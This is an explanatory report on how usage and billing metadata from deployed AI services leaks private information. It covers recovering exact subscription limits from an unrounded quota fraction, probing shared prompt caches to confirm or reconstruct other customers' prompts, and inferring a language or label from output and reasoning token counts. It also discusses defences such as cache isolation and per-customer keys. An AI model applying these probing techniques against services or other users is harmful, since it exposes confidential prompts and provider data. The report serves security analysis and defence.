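# Side-channel leakage from the usage and billing metadata of deployed AI systems

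## Usage figures, who sees them and what they depend on

Companies that sell access to AI models tell their customers how much text went in, how much came out, which model answered and what it cost. This information is usage metadata, meaning what a system reports about a request or an account, as distinct from the text of the prompts and answers. Customers need it to understand and check their bills. But some usage figures also depend on things that the provider or another user meant to keep private, such as a model's hidden reasoning or the subject of a colleague's questions. Someone who sees such a figure and knows how it depends on the private information can sometimes infer that information. How much they can infer varies a lot, and depends in large part on exactly what the figure counts.

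### Tokens

Language models read and write text in small units called tokens. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token can be anything from a single character to a whole word, and as a rule of thumb, 100 tokens are about 75 English words. The US Declaration of Independence comes to 1,695 tokens, according to OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them*. How text is split into tokens varies with the model and the language, and even a capital letter or a leading space can change it.

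A model writes its answer one token at a time. It takes all the text so far, computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text, and runs again on the longer text. It stops when it picks a special end marker or reaches a limit. So a 300-token answer takes roughly 300 runs of the model, though some systems need slightly fewer because they check several tokens at once. The prompt takes less time per token, because the model can process all of its tokens in parallel.

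In OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from November 2026, the GPT-6 Astra model costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The three cheaper models on the list have the same one-to-five ratio. Because longer answers cost more, anyone who knows the cost of an answer can infer something about its length.

### The record of a single request

Software sends requests to a model through an API (a programming interface) and gets a usage record back with each answer. The smallest example in OpenAI's *Reviewing API usage and costs* lists 13 input tokens, 7 output tokens and a total of 20, but real records contain more information.

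Input tokens cover everything the model read, which is usually more than the user typed. OpenAI counts the markers that separate messages, the descriptions of any tools, and attached images and files. Applications built on the model often put their own instructions before the user's question, and those count too. If an application shows its users the raw figure, someone who typed 40 tokens and sees an input count of 1,240 can tell that about 1,200 tokens of other material were sent with the question.

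Cached tokens are the input tokens for which the provider reused stored processing from an earlier request with the same opening text. A developer posted some usage records in the OpenAI forum thread *How to use cached_tokens field to calculate cost estimation*. One record has 6,122 input tokens, none of them cached, and the next has 6,491, of which 6,184 were cached. Unlike the other figures in the record, the cached count depends on what somebody sent earlier as well as on the current request.

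Output tokens include everything the model writes, and with many current models most of that is invisible because they generate reasoning tokens before they answer. According to OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, they may generate anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens, depending on the complexity of the problem. The API withholds the reasoning or returns it only in encrypted form, but the usage record still includes the exact number of reasoning tokens. OpenAI bills reasoning at the output rate, so without this count customers would be paying for text they can neither read nor measure.

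The response also includes the name of the model that answered. The name reveals little if the customer chose the model, but it can reveal more if a router (software that picks a model for each request) chose it, because the router's choice can depend on what the request was about.

The last figure is cost. OpenAI's usage record contains token counts and leaves the multiplication to the customer, whereas the developer toolkit from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adds a running estimate in dollars. VeitB, a member of OpenAI's forum, went through the method in the thread *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, for a request with 500 ordinary input tokens, 2,000 cached ones, 3,000 reasoning tokens and a visible answer of 300. At GPT-6 Astra's prices it comes out like this:

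| Kind of token | Count | Price per million | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input | 500 | $10 | $0.005 |
| Cached input | 2,000 | $1 | $0.002 |
| Reasoning | 3,000 | $50 | $0.150 |
| Visible answer | 300 | $50 | $0.015 |
| Total | 5,800 | | $0.172 |

About 87% of this bill pays for text that the customer never sees. (The sum leaves out the separate charge that newer OpenAI models carry for writing text into the cache in the first place.)

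### Dashboards, bills and quota displays

Organisations also get summaries of usage across all their members. At OpenAI, an organisation's owner and anyone with the right permission can open a usage dashboard, filter it to one named user and view the usage minute by minute. Software can fetch similar data for text requests in intervals of a minute, an hour or, by default, a day.

For each interval, OpenAI's *Usage* lists the number of requests and the summed input, cached and output tokens, which an administrator can split by user, API key or model. If only one request falls into an interval, the sums are that request's own counts, so the summing hides nothing. The sample reply in an earlier edition of OpenAI's *Usage* covers a whole day with only one request, for 45 characters of synthetic speech. Single-request intervals must be common when the intervals last one minute and a person is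 typing questions by hand. The summaries have no separate field for reasoning tokens, which are included in the output total.

Anthropic's *Usage Report* offers the same three intervals and can also split usage by user account. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it gives a daily record per email address. The sample entry has 15 sessions, 342 added lines of code, $1.86 spent on one model and $0.42 on another, and a tally of how often the user accepted or rejected the agent's edits. Neither company's organisation report has a field for the energy or compute time used by a text request. OpenAI counts seconds for audio transcription, but those measure the work submitted, as tokens do.

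Billing data can range from a single monthly total to something very close to a log, but it is usually coarser than token data. OpenAI's *Costs* interface reports only whole days, though an administrator can split a day by user or by line item, and a line item can be as narrow as the input tokens of GPT-6 Astra. In August 2025 Anthropic likewise limited its API cost reports to whole days. For customers on the Claude Enterprise plan, however, Anthropic's *Get Cost Over Time* interface now reports costs by the minute, split by model and token type, for any user the administrator picks.

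Flat-rate subscribers instead see a quota fraction, which is the amount they have used divided by their limit, shown as a percentage or a decimal. A provider can display this fraction without publishing either number, but if it shows enough decimal places, a subscriber who knows their own usage may be able to calculate the limit.

### When a figure becomes a side channel

A side channel is an observable by-product of a computation that depends on information someone meant to keep hidden. The idea is much older than language models. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (Chen, 2026) lists some related leaks outside the field. In the anonymity network Tor, choosing a path based partly on the user's location reveals that location. The advertisements a platform picks for someone, taken together, reveal private facts about that person.

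A usage figure leaks information only if it changes when the secret changes and the person looking at it doesn't already know the secret. Users learn nothing from the length of their own prompts, but their managers might. Even then, the secret can be hard to infer because other things also affect the figure. An answer may be long because the topic is delicate or because the user asked for a long answer. Chen faces a similar problem, since sensitive requests differ from others in length and observers can often see token counts anyway. Chen therefore compares requests of matched length to find out what the choice of model reveals beyond length.

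There are three ways to learn a figure, and it's worth keeping them apart because they call for different remedies.

The simplest is that the system reports it. A reported token count is exact, and it belongs to one known request.

An observer can also calculate the number of output tokens from a bill by dividing the charge by the price per token. For example, a charge of $0.165 for GPT-6 Astra's output, at $50 per million tokens, corresponds to 3,300 tokens. The observer can't tell from this total how many requests it covers or how much of it was hidden reasoning.

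An observer can also estimate usage from outside the service, using timing or network traffic. Since the model produces tokens one after another, a longer answer takes longer. Many services also stream the answer while the model is still writing, so the sizes and spacing of the encrypted packets vary with the text. Chen cites two attacks that work this way. Whisper Leak infers the topic of a conversation from packet sizes and timing, and an attack by Pouryousef and colleagues identifies the model that served a request. A provider cannot stop either attack by rounding the usage figures it reports.

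### Who is looking, and for what

Ordinary customers who are curious about the provider are the best-placed observers, because they see exact records of their own requests and can choose what to send, repeat it, and change one thing at a time. They may want to learn the real limit behind a quota display, an application's hidden instructions, or something about the reasoning that the provider withholds.

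A customer trying to learn another customer's prompts is in a much weaker position, because almost everything in their usage record depends only on their own requests. The cached-token count can be an exception if the provider lets customers share a cache.

People inside the user's own organisation can also see usage figures. Many companies send all their requests through a gateway, software that sits between their applications and the models and keeps records of the traffic. Chen surveyed eleven gateways, routers and cloud platforms. At least six let the organisation record the model and caller for each request while text logging is off. This is the default for two popular gateways, OpenRouter and LiteLLM. An administrator can then see each colleague's sequence of requests without seeing their text, and in an OpenRouter organisation every member can see the model, cost and timing of everyone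 else's usage. The security team gets the same data if the company exports its logs. The finance department typically sees less, perhaps totals per user and day. A bill-only observer sees only totals for a user or a period, with no individual requests and no text. In all these cases, the secret is what a colleague has been asking about, and Chen's categories include medical questions, self-harm, harassment and sexual content.

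Chen gives some decent reasons why an administrator might rely on usage records instead of switching on text logging. Company policy or the law may forbid text logging. It also captures only future requests, while the usage records of past ones already exist. And usage records often outlive the text. For example, Helicone, another gateway, sets a three-month expiry on request and response bodies in its self-hosted version, but not on the rest of the record. The outside firms that host or monitor gateways are in a similar position. Some of them receive model names, token counts, costs and user identifiers even in privacy modes that strip out the text.

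The network eavesdropper has the least information. This observer tries to infer what a conversation is about from encrypted packets, without any usage record.

### Measuring how well an inference works

Most of these inferences produce a score, such as how likely a user is to have asked medical questions, and the scores are sometimes wrong. Researchers often summarise their quality with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the method ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

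Suppose an administrator guesses that medical questions get long answers, and ranks five colleagues by their average output tokens. The three who asked medical questions average 900, 700 and 400 tokens, and the two who didn't average 500 and 300. The asker has the higher average in five of the six possible pairs of one asker and one non-asker, all except 400 against 500, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would have counted as half a pair.

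In a test on a real value, Chen tried to distinguish users who often asked medical questions from users with no medical requests, using twenty routing decisions for each, and got a score of 0.71 with one router. Chen calls the result exploratory because the automatic labels for medical content failed the study's own validity check.

Even when the AUC is high, most of the people flagged can be false positives, because AUC ignores how rare the positive cases are. For example, a yes/no flag that catches 80% of the askers and wrongly picks out 10% of everyone else has an AUC of 0.85. In a company of 1,000 people with 10 askers, it would flag 8 askers and 99 other people, so an administrator who acted on that list would be wrong about twelve times as often as right.

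## Exact plan limits recovered from an unrounded quota fraction

In January 2026 a Claude subscriber who writes online as she-llac worked out the usage limits on its paid plans, which Anthropic had never published. She-llac started from the quota fraction. Claude's usage page showed it as a whole percentage, but the browser also received it unrounded with each chat answer, as a value such as 0.16327272727272726, in data that the chat window doesn't display.

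Subscribers had very little other information about their limits. Anthropic's *About Claude's Max Plan Usage* described the two Max plans only as offering 5 or 20 times more usage per five-hour session than the cheaper Pro plan. When Anthropic announced additional weekly limits in July 2025, it gave their rough sizes in hours. Neowin's *Claude Code gets throttled as Anthropic rolls out fresh usage caps* lists 40 to 80 hours a week with the mid-sized Sonnet 4 model for Pro, 140 to 280 for the $100 Max plan and 240 to 480 for the $200 one. The unit of usage was also unclear, since Anthropic tells users that it doesn't count messages, and that each message uses an amount proportional to the work needed to answer it.

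### From a decimal to a fraction

If the server counts both usage and the limit in whole units (credits, in she-llac's post), the long decimal is one whole number divided by another, and an observer with enough digits can recover the fraction.

Computers usually store decimals as 64-bit double-precision floating-point numbers, which can't represent every number exactly. Near 0.163, the numbers that the format can hold are about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ apart, and the computer picks the closest one. So the true value could be anywhere in a tiny interval around the printed decimal. Infinitely many fractions lie in that interval, but nearly all of them have enormous denominators. The post uses a Stern-Brocot search to find the simplest one.

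The search starts with two fractions on either side of the target, 0/1 and 1/1. Adding the numerators and adding the denominators always gives a fraction in between, here 1/2. The target is smaller, so 1/2 becomes the new upper end and the next candidate is 1/3. The search continues through 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6 to 1/7, which is too small and becomes the new lower end. The next candidates are 2/13, 3/19 and so on up to 8/49, which is about 0.163265 and still slightly too small. The search reaches 449/2750 after 56 more candidates, 69 in all.

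The fraction 449/2750 equals 0.16327272…, with the 27 repeating, and has the smallest denominator of any fraction in the interval. The printed decimal ends in 26 because the computer could only store a nearby number.

Two different fractions with denominators *p* and *q* differ by at least 1/(*pq*), so any fraction other than 449/2750 in such a narrow interval would need a denominator of more than 13 trillion. Unless the plan's limit is that large, 449/2750 is correct.

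### From several fractions to the limit

The search returns a fraction in its lowest terms, so the limit must be 2,750 or a multiple of it. For example, someone who has used 538,800 credits out of 3,300,000 also gets 449/2750, because dividing both numbers by 1,200 gives that fraction.

The same is true of every other reading on the same plan, as long as the limit stays the same. The limit must be a multiple of all the denominators, and so of their least common multiple, the smallest number that they all divide. The post's second example is 11401/75000. Breaking the numbers into prime factors shows how far the two examples go:

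| Number | Prime factors |
|---|---|
| First denominator: 2,750 | 2 × 5³ × 11 |
| Second denominator: 75,000 | 2³ × 3 × 5⁵ |
| Their least common multiple: 825,000 | 2³ × 3 × 5⁵ × 11 |
| Limit reported in the post: 3,300,000 | 2⁵ × 3 × 5⁵ × 11 |

These two readings alone don't establish the reported limit of 3,300,000 credits per five hours. They are equally consistent with 825,000, 1,650,000 or any other multiple of 825,000. The missing factor of four has to come from further readings. Any reading taken after an odd number of credits would supply it, because an odd number can't cancel any factor of two in the limit.

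A few readings are usually enough to recover the exact limit. If the number of credits used is effectively random, a single reading has about a 24% chance of revealing the full limit, which happens when nothing cancels in the fraction. The least common multiple of the denominators equals the full limit about 63% of the time with two readings and about 96% of the time with five.

The least common multiple of the denominators can't exceed the limit as long as each fraction is right, but there is no proof that it has reached the limit. The best evidence is that it stops changing. If it stays the same for ten more readings, it could still be missing a factor of two only if the number of credits spent was even at all ten, which has about a 1 in 1,000 chance.

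The user doesn't need to know how many tokens they have sent for any of this. The fractions are enough.

### The limits and the price of a token

These are the limits in the post, in credits:

| Plan | Per five hours | Per week | Five-hour limit compared with Pro | Weekly limit compared with Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro ($20 a month) | 550,000 | 5,000,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Max 5× ($100) | 3,300,000 | 41,666,700 | 6 | 8.3 |
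| Max 20× ($200) | 11,000,000 | 83,333,300 | 20 | 16.7 |

The cheaper Max plan therefore allowed more usage than its name implied, while the more expensive one allowed as much as its name implied only within a session. The expensive plan's weekly limit was just twice that of the cheaper plan, which was half the price.

A limit in credits means little to anyone who doesn't know what a credit buys. With the limit known, though, a subscriber can take the fraction before and after a message, multiply the difference by the limit, and get the number of credits that the message cost. The post's author then looked for a formula that would turn the token counts into those costs. This part is guesswork checked against logged data, whereas the limits follow from the arithmetic. The formula that fitted multiplies input and output tokens by separate weights, adds the results and rounds up to a whole credit:

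| Model | Credits per input token | Credits per output token |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku (smallest) | 2/15 | 10/15 |
| Sonnet | 6/15 | 30/15 |
| Opus (largest) | 10/15 | 50/15 |

Except for cached input, the weights are in the same proportions as Anthropic's API prices at the time, which makes them more believable. The API charged a tenth of the normal input price for cached input, but according to the post, subscribers got it free.

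Together, these numbers show how heavily a company discounts its subscriptions, which it might well prefer to keep private. The weekly limit on the $100 plan is 62.5 million Opus input tokens. At the API price of $5 per million, that's about $312 a week, or roughly $1,350 a month. Cached input widens the gap, since programs that repeatedly send the same long text pay for it each time through the API. A short summary of the post from 29 January, *Researcher Reverse-Engineers Claude's Pricing Through Floating-Point Side Channel*, puts the advantage of a subscription at up to 36 times for this kind of use.

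### How well the numbers hold up

One person wrote, checked and self-published the post's analysis. Anthropic doesn't seem to have commented on it publicly. However, the post's numbers can be tested on some data from another user, and they fit it surprisingly well.

*Anthropic api limits* (andrew-kramer-inno, 2025), published in December 2025, the month before the post, lists a few quota fractions from Claude Code. They were in the response headers, the technical information sent with each answer. The user suggested intercepting the program's encrypted traffic to see them, and warned that this might break Anthropic's terms of service. The notes don't give the plan or the model, or calculate any limits.

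The five-hour reading was 0.042598363636363636. Multiplied by 11,000,000, the post's figure for Max 20×, it gives 468,582 credits, a whole number. That reading alone narrows the limit only to a multiple of 5,500,000, because 468,582 and 11,000,000 share a factor of two.

The weekly reading, 0.3068459187383675, is better evidence. It is 25,570,483/83,333,300 in lowest terms, and the denominator is exactly the weekly limit that the post reports for the same plan. This match is very unlikely to be chance. The denominator's size alone is not evidence, because a search on a random decimal of this length would also return some denominator in the tens or hundreds of millions.

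The weekly limits are close to the largest that the method can handle. Two different fractions with denominators below about 95 million can't share a floating-point number, so a reading can match only one such fraction. If Anthropic had counted in units ten times smaller, the weekly limit would have been over 800 million, and a single reading would not have been enough to identify it.

andrew-kramer-inno also logged the effect of individual requests. One request stored 4,325 tokens in the cache, and the quota fraction rose by an amount equal to 2,889 credits. Counting these tokens as ordinary input, along with three further input tokens and one output token, the post's formula for Opus gives 2,888.67, which rounds up to 2,889. A second request reused the stored text and cost 6 credits. The formula gives 5.33 for the three new input tokens and one output token, so again it matches after rounding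 up, and the cached text must have been free. At the API's one-tenth rate the request would have cost 294 credits.

This is good evidence for the Max 20× limits and the Opus weights, but it doesn't test the Pro and Max 5× limits or the Sonnet and Haiku weights.

Alex Dobrushskiy, who runs coding agents on Claude, saved about 3,600 snapshots of his usage percentages in February and March 2026, which allow a rougher check of the Max 5× limits. His *Claude Max $100 vs $200* reports that using up one five-hour allowance on the $100 plan consumed 8.2% of the weekly allowance in one weekly cycle and 8.9% in another, compared with 15.1% on the $200 plan. The recovered limits imply 7.9% for the $100 plan and 13.2% for the $200 plan. Both sources show that the weekly limit is much tighter relative to the five-hour limit on the $200 plan, but all of Dobrushskiy's figures are somewhat higher than they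 should be if the recovered limits are right.

Dobrushskiy also calculates that the $200 plan has 2.16 times the weekly allowance of the $100 plan, close to the post's ratio of 2. But he assumes from the plans' names that the five-hour limits differ by a factor of four. The post puts that factor at 3.3, and with that number his data would give about 1.8. He also says that Opus uses about five times as much of the allowance as Sonnet, but he doesn't show a measurement for this, and the post's weights imply 1.7. Percentages can show roughly how limits compare, but they are much less useful for settling disagreements like these.

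### What has changed since

The limits in the post are probably out of date. In March 2026, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Thariq, an Anthropic employee, had posted an explanation on X after several days of complaints. He said subscribers would now use up their five-hour allowance faster on weekdays between 5am and 11am Pacific time, while the weekly limits stayed the same. He expected about 7% of users to hit limits they wouldn't have hit before.

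Thariq's explanation does not specify whether Anthropic had lowered the limit during those hours or raised the number of credits charged per token. Anyone with access to the unrounded fraction could find out, because a lower limit would change the denominators, while a higher charge would leave them unchanged and increase the number of credits each message uses.

By November 2026 the plans had changed. Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* describes Max as having five times Pro's usage, both every five hours and every week, and lists a separate Ultra plan for people who need more. The ratios in the post were 6 and 8.3, so if five is meant exactly, at least some of the limits have changed. The page still gives no limits in tokens or credits.

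It's less clear whether the fraction itself is still exact. The January summary says that the leak existed before a "rounding fix", but this contradicts the post that it summarises. Two browser extensions, both called *Claude Counter*, suggest that the leak stayed open for at least a few months. They show subscribers more precise usage bars than Claude's own page does. The product descriptions for pauljones0's extension, listed in March 2026, and Haider's, updated in May, both say that the extension reads the unrounded fraction from the chat data, but the developers may not have checked this with every update.

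Rounding the fraction on the usage page did not hide the plan limits from users while the chat data and the Claude Code headers carried the same fraction unrounded. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, in an edition from the days of Claude 3 Opus, says that API customers get a rounded count of their remaining tokens. Those customers also get the limit itself in a neighbouring header, so they don't need to infer it.

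## Cached-token counts and other customers' prompts

An unrounded quota fraction tells subscribers something about the provider. The cached-token count can tell them something about other customers.

### How prompt caching works

As a model reads a prompt, it computes intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, which it uses again when it processes later tokens. The server stores them in the KV cache. A token's keys and values depend on the tokens before it but not on the ones after it. If two prompts have the same first 3,000 tokens, the results for those tokens are therefore the same, and a provider that kept them from the first prompt can load them for the second and process only the new part. The match has to run unbroken from the first token, so if the prompts differ in the tenth word, the provider can't reuse anything from there on.

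According to OpenAI's guide to prompt caching, its models from GPT-5.6 onwards cache prompt openings of at least 1,024 tokens and keep them for at least 30 minutes by default. Writing text into the cache costs 1.25 times the ordinary input price, and reading it back costs a tenth of the ordinary price, or a twentieth on a few models. At the one-tenth rate, a company that sends the same long instructions with ten requests pays 2.15 times the ordinary price of sending them once, instead of ten times. Customers want this discount and need the cached-token count to check that they got it.

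The cache stores numbers computed from a prompt, not the text itself. In *Is Implicit Caching Prompt Retention?*, a post on the website of the gateway company OpenRouter, Clark (2025) argued partly from this that automatic caching doesn't amount to retaining customers' data. He thought the numbers would be hard to turn back into a prompt, even for someone who had them. But other customers can learn something about the prompt without the numbers, by finding out whether their own text matches it.

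### What a hit reveals

Suppose someone sends a confidential merger agreement to a model for the first time, and the usage record shows 3,000 cached tokens. Someone else who shares the cache must have sent the agreement recently. The cache hit doesn't reveal who sent it or, if their question came after the document, what they asked about it. A hit on public text, such as a popular prompt template, means very little.

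An observer can also try to reconstruct text they have never seen. They start from an opening they know or can guess, then try different continuations to see which produces a cache hit. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) describes how someone might recover a customer's name this way from a support application that puts account details in front of each question.

It's hard to say how much private information is at risk. Pennas and colleagues ran an automatic detector of personal information over four public collections of prompts, and it flagged between 19% and 76% of the prompts in each. A small language model could fill in the hidden details in 23% to 52.5% of cases. This test measured how guessable the details are and did not attack a running service. The detector's definition of personal information is also very broad. One of the paper's examples is a request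 to summarise an article about Barack Obama's visit to Berlin.

Commercial caches usually match text in large steps, which makes it harder to reconstruct another customer's prompt. On OpenAI's newer models, the reusable opening of a prompt normally ends where a whole message ends, and on GPT-5.5 the possible end points are 2,048 tokens apart. A guess produces a hit only if it is correct all the way to the next end point. An observer could plausibly recover a single missing name in an otherwise known form, but not a letter whose wording they don't know.

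### Detecting shared caches from response times

In the first big test of commercial services, *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li, Kuditipudi and colleagues, 2025) used response times rather than cached-token counts. Responses start sooner after a cache hit because the model has less to process first. The paper compared response times for prompts that should have been in the cache with those for new prompts, and tested statistically whether the two sets differed. If they still differed when one customer had sent the original prompt and another sent the matching one, the provider was sharing its cache between customers.

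Seven companies, including OpenAI, were sharing caches between customers. Gu and colleagues contacted them before publication and worked with them on fixes. OpenAI now states in its guide that caches are not shared across organisations.

Gu and colleagues also found evidence in the timings that OpenAI's embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, was a decoder-only Transformer. OpenAI hadn't made this public. In a decoder-only Transformer, each token's results depend only on earlier text. Results for a shared opening can be reused only in a model of this kind, because otherwise a different ending would change them.

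Response time is a noisy signal, though. Pennas and colleagues measured the delay before the first token on several open models and found that the gap between cache hits and misses grew with the size of the model and the length of the shared text. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, showed hardly any gap. The gap also shrank on faster chips, and it almost disappeared when the server was busy, because requests spent most of the delay waiting in a queue. A reported cached-token count does not depend on timing, so it is the same on a busy server as on an idle one, and it also shows how much of the text matched.

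### CacheProbe and the shared account

Separating caches by organisation protects customers only if the provider can tell those customers apart. OpenRouter forwards its customers' requests to many providers, using its own credentials unless a customer supplies theirs. Thousands of unrelated customers then look like one organisation to the provider.

CacheProbe, a study published in May 2026, tested whether one customer could get cache hits on another's text. The experiments ran in November and December 2025 on OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. They covered six credential set-ups, some with direct access and some through OpenRouter, with 250 pairs of samples for each. The prompts were 4,096 tokens long and shared 95% of their text, so a full match would cover about 3,891 tokens.

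With direct access, all three providers kept different customers apart. Through OpenRouter the results were worse, and they differed by provider.

With Groq, the difference in response times was too small to meet the study's threshold for detecting a shared cache, so an audit based only on timing would have cleared the service. But the cached-token field showed a hit every time. Groq is known for its very fast chips, which may be why the timing signal was so weak.

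At Fireworks, by contrast, the evidence of cache sharing came from response times alone, so removing the cached-token field would have made no difference. Clark's post suggests that such cases may be common, because more providers reuse stored results internally than offer customers a discount for it.

The OpenAI result is harder to interpret. The hit rate through OpenRouter was 4.8% (12 in 250), and CacheProbe required 50% to count as a detection. That threshold seems too high for testing whether customers are isolated, though it is reasonable for testing whether a provider routinely shares a cache. A match thousands of tokens long is very unlikely to happen by chance, so even 12 suggest that customers were not reliably isolated.

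The low rate may be due to how OpenAI stores cached text. According to its guide, cached results sit on individual machines, and a request can reuse them only if it reaches a machine that has them. If so, most of the protection came from chance in how requests were routed. An attacker would still miss about 95% of correct guesses. Retrying doesn't help much, because the first attempt may ithave cached the guess, and then a later hit proves nothing. A hit on the first attempt, however, would be strong evidence that the guess was correct.

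CacheProbe showed that the separation between customers failed, but it did not recover an unknown prompt. The experimenters knew the text they were looking for. A real attacker would have to guess the text while it was still in the right provider's cache.

### The charge shows the hit too

If a provider discounts cached tokens, hiding their count does very little to prevent the leak, because the customer can infer a cache hit from the lower price.

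One of CacheProbe's prompts has 3,891 tokens that match the cache and 205 that don't. At a 90% discount, the matching tokens cost as much as 389 ordinary ones, so the whole prompt costs as much as about 594 ordinary tokens, compared with 4,096 if there is no hit. The observer knows the prompt's length and the price per token, so they can tell from the charge whether there was a hit.

A smaller discount doesn't hide a cache hit either. The table below lists discounts from OpenAI's guide and OpenRouter's *Prompt caching*, and omits any charge for writing to the cache.

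| Discount on cached text | Example | Charge after a hit, in full-price tokens | Charge without a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Groq, through OpenRouter | 2,151 | 4,096 |
| 75% | Grok, through OpenRouter | 1,178 | 4,096 |
| 90% | Most OpenAI models since GPT-5.6 | 594 | 4,096 |
| 95% | GPT-6.2 Astra | 400 | 4,096 |

Write charges make the gap wider. On OpenAI's newer models, a miss that stores the whole prompt costs as much as 5,120 ordinary tokens.

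Reporting only totals wouldn't necessarily help, because an observer can open a new account and send a single request, so that the total covers only that request. A quota display reveals a cache hit just as well if cached text uses less of the quota, as it did in the Claude Code log from December 2025. That user was reusing their own text, but a hit on a stranger's text would look the same if the cache were shared.

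To hide cache hits completely, a provider would have to charge the same price and take the same time to respond whether or not the prompt was cached. Its customers would then get no benefit from the cache.

### Which remedies remove the cause

The leak exists because one customer's request can match cached text that another customer sent. Giving each customer a separate cache prevents these matches and removes the signal they produce in the cached-token count, the charge and the response time.

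Isolating customers' caches slows responses, because customers can no longer reuse each other's cached text. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, found that isolation raised the typical wait for the first token by roughly 45% on a model with 14 billion parameters under moderate load, and several-fold on smaller models under heavier load. Pennas and colleagues report that their own system, which isolates only suspicious text, achieves up to 70% more cache reuse and up to 30% lower latency than isolating every user. Both teams were promoting an alternative to isolation, so they probably did not test it under the most favourable conditions. They also isolated individual users, whereas a provider that isolates organisations, as OpenAI does, loses much less cache reuse because a company's employees can still share its long standard instructions.

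The alternatives were designed to stop timing attacks, and they work less well on services that report cached tokens. Yan and Zhang's system counts how many different continuations people try after the same sensitive opening. Once there are too many, it delays the answers so that a cache hit takes as long as a miss. The paper explicitly excludes leaks through token counts. The delay doesn't hide a hit if the usage record still shows that 3,891 tokens came from the cache.

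The system from Pennas and colleagues flags text that several users have reused and then blocks further reuse, which removes the cause of the leak for that text. To reduce overhead, it turns this protection on only when the timing of hits and misses differs enough for an attacker to distinguish them. On a busy server the difference is often too small, so the protection stays off, but a cached-token count would still distinguish hits from misses. A provider that reports the count would have to leave the protection on all the time, and even then the first hit might appear in the count.

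Rounding the count is an even weaker defense. OpenAI rounds it down to a multiple of 128 for its older models, so 3,891 becomes 3,840, which still reveals a cache hit.

Customers can also protect themselves, most simply by using their own account with the provider, either directly or by giving the gateway their own credentials. The provider's separation between organisations then applies to them. This doesn't protect colleagues from each other, because they still share the organisation's cache.

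Another option is to make the opening of the prompt impossible to guess. NVIDIA's *Structuring Applications to Secure the KV Cache* recommends putting a unique session identifier early in the prompt, so that another customer's prompt can't match beyond that point unless it contains the same identifier. A new identifier for every session also stops customers from reusing their own cached text between sessions. Using one long, secret random string for all of a customer's requests would avoid that. The string protects only the text after it. On OpenAI's service, tool definitions come before the developer's instructions, so a string placed in the instructions would leave the tool definitions unprotected.

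Gateways, and any other company that serves many customers through one account, can do the equivalent on their customers' behalf. OpenAI lets them attach a cache key to each request and keeps cache reuse separate for each key. CacheProbe treated this key as a routing hint, but OpenAI's guide now recommends a separate key for each customer, partly to help prevent "cache-hit probing". The company has to apply the keys consistently. If customers can choose their own keys, the keys also need to be harder to guess than `customer_123`.

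### What OpenRouter has done since

OpenRouter doesn't seem to have replied publicly to CacheProbe. In December 2026 its guide to prompt caching still listed the cached-token count among the figures it returns, along with a separate `cache_discount` field for the money saved. The guide describes how OpenRouter sends related requests to the same provider to get more cache hits, but not whether it keeps its customers separate in the providers' caches, so it's unclear whether the leak is still open.

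In May 2026 OpenRouter (2026) announced a cache that is separate for every API key, even within one account. This does not fix the leak, because the new cache stores complete answers on OpenRouter's own servers. OpenRouter's *Response caching* explains that it is independent of the prompt caching that providers do.

In November, OpenRouter removed three providers, according to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*. Researchers at the security firm Dragos had planted fake credentials in about two million prompts. People then used those credentials, which proved that someone was reading prompts at the companies that host the models, and separate caches would not have prevented this.

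## The length of answers and of hidden reasoning

The cached-token count depends on text that somebody sent earlier, but the output and reasoning counts depend on what the model writes. Models write more for some questions, languages and conclusions than for others, so these counts can reveal something about the content. Every request has an output count, which makes this leak far more widespread than the one through shared caches. It's also less precise, because many different answers have the same length.

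### Why length carries content

The same sentence takes different numbers of tokens in different languages. The software that splits text into tokens has a fixed vocabulary derived from a large body of text. If most of that text is English, common English words get their own tokens, while words in rarer languages break into fragments. *Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024) reports that models built mainly for English can need up to 13 times as many tokens for some languages as for English. The gap is smaller for multilingual models, but some languages still take 2.5 times as many.

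Length can also depend on the model's conclusion. Companies use models to sort text into categories and often ask for an explanation of each decision. Zhang and his co-authors found that models tend to write longer explanations for some categories than for others. For example, when Google's Gemma 2 judged whether two arguments took the same side, it wrote more about the pairs it called "Not Similar". Refusals are also often much shorter than answers.

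Hidden reasoning is longer for harder problems, and misleading information can also lengthen it. *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) reports that when a reasoning model received extra information with each question, its responses were shortest if the information was helpful and much longer if it was misleading. A high reasoning token count could therefore be a sign of a contradiction in the user's documents, even if the answer doesn't mention one.

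### Inferring a language or a label from the count

*Time Will Tell*, from December 2024, was the first paper to present the total number of output tokens as a side channel. The attacker it describes watches encrypted traffic, knows what the application does, and can use the application to learn how long its answers usually are.

In the first experiment, the attacker tried to work out which language a user was translating into. The attacker sent 1,000 sentences per language through the translation model and calculated the ratios of output bytes to output tokens and of output bytes to input bytes for each translation. The ratios for each language formed a cluster. The attacker then calculated the same ratios for 50 of the user's translations and picked the language with the most similar cluster.

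The table gives the average precision (the share of guesses that were right) for translations from English. Random guessing would be right about one time in ten.

| Translation model | With the exact token count | With response time instead |
|---|---|---|
| Tower | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| M2M100 | 77.3% | 75.8% |
| MBart50 | 80.6% | 81.3% |

With Tower, the attacker identified Chinese, Russian and Korean every time but often confused Spanish with related languages. The attacker guessed correctly 48% of the time from a single translation and 66% of the time from ten.

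Without the token count, using only the ratio of output bytes to input bytes, the attacker still achieved around 70% precision with Tower. An eavesdropper can see these byte lengths in the traffic, so hiding the token count would reduce the leak but leave most of it. A colleague with access to the usage records would have token counts but no byte lengths. They could compare output tokens with input tokens, but this is a different test and probably a weaker one.

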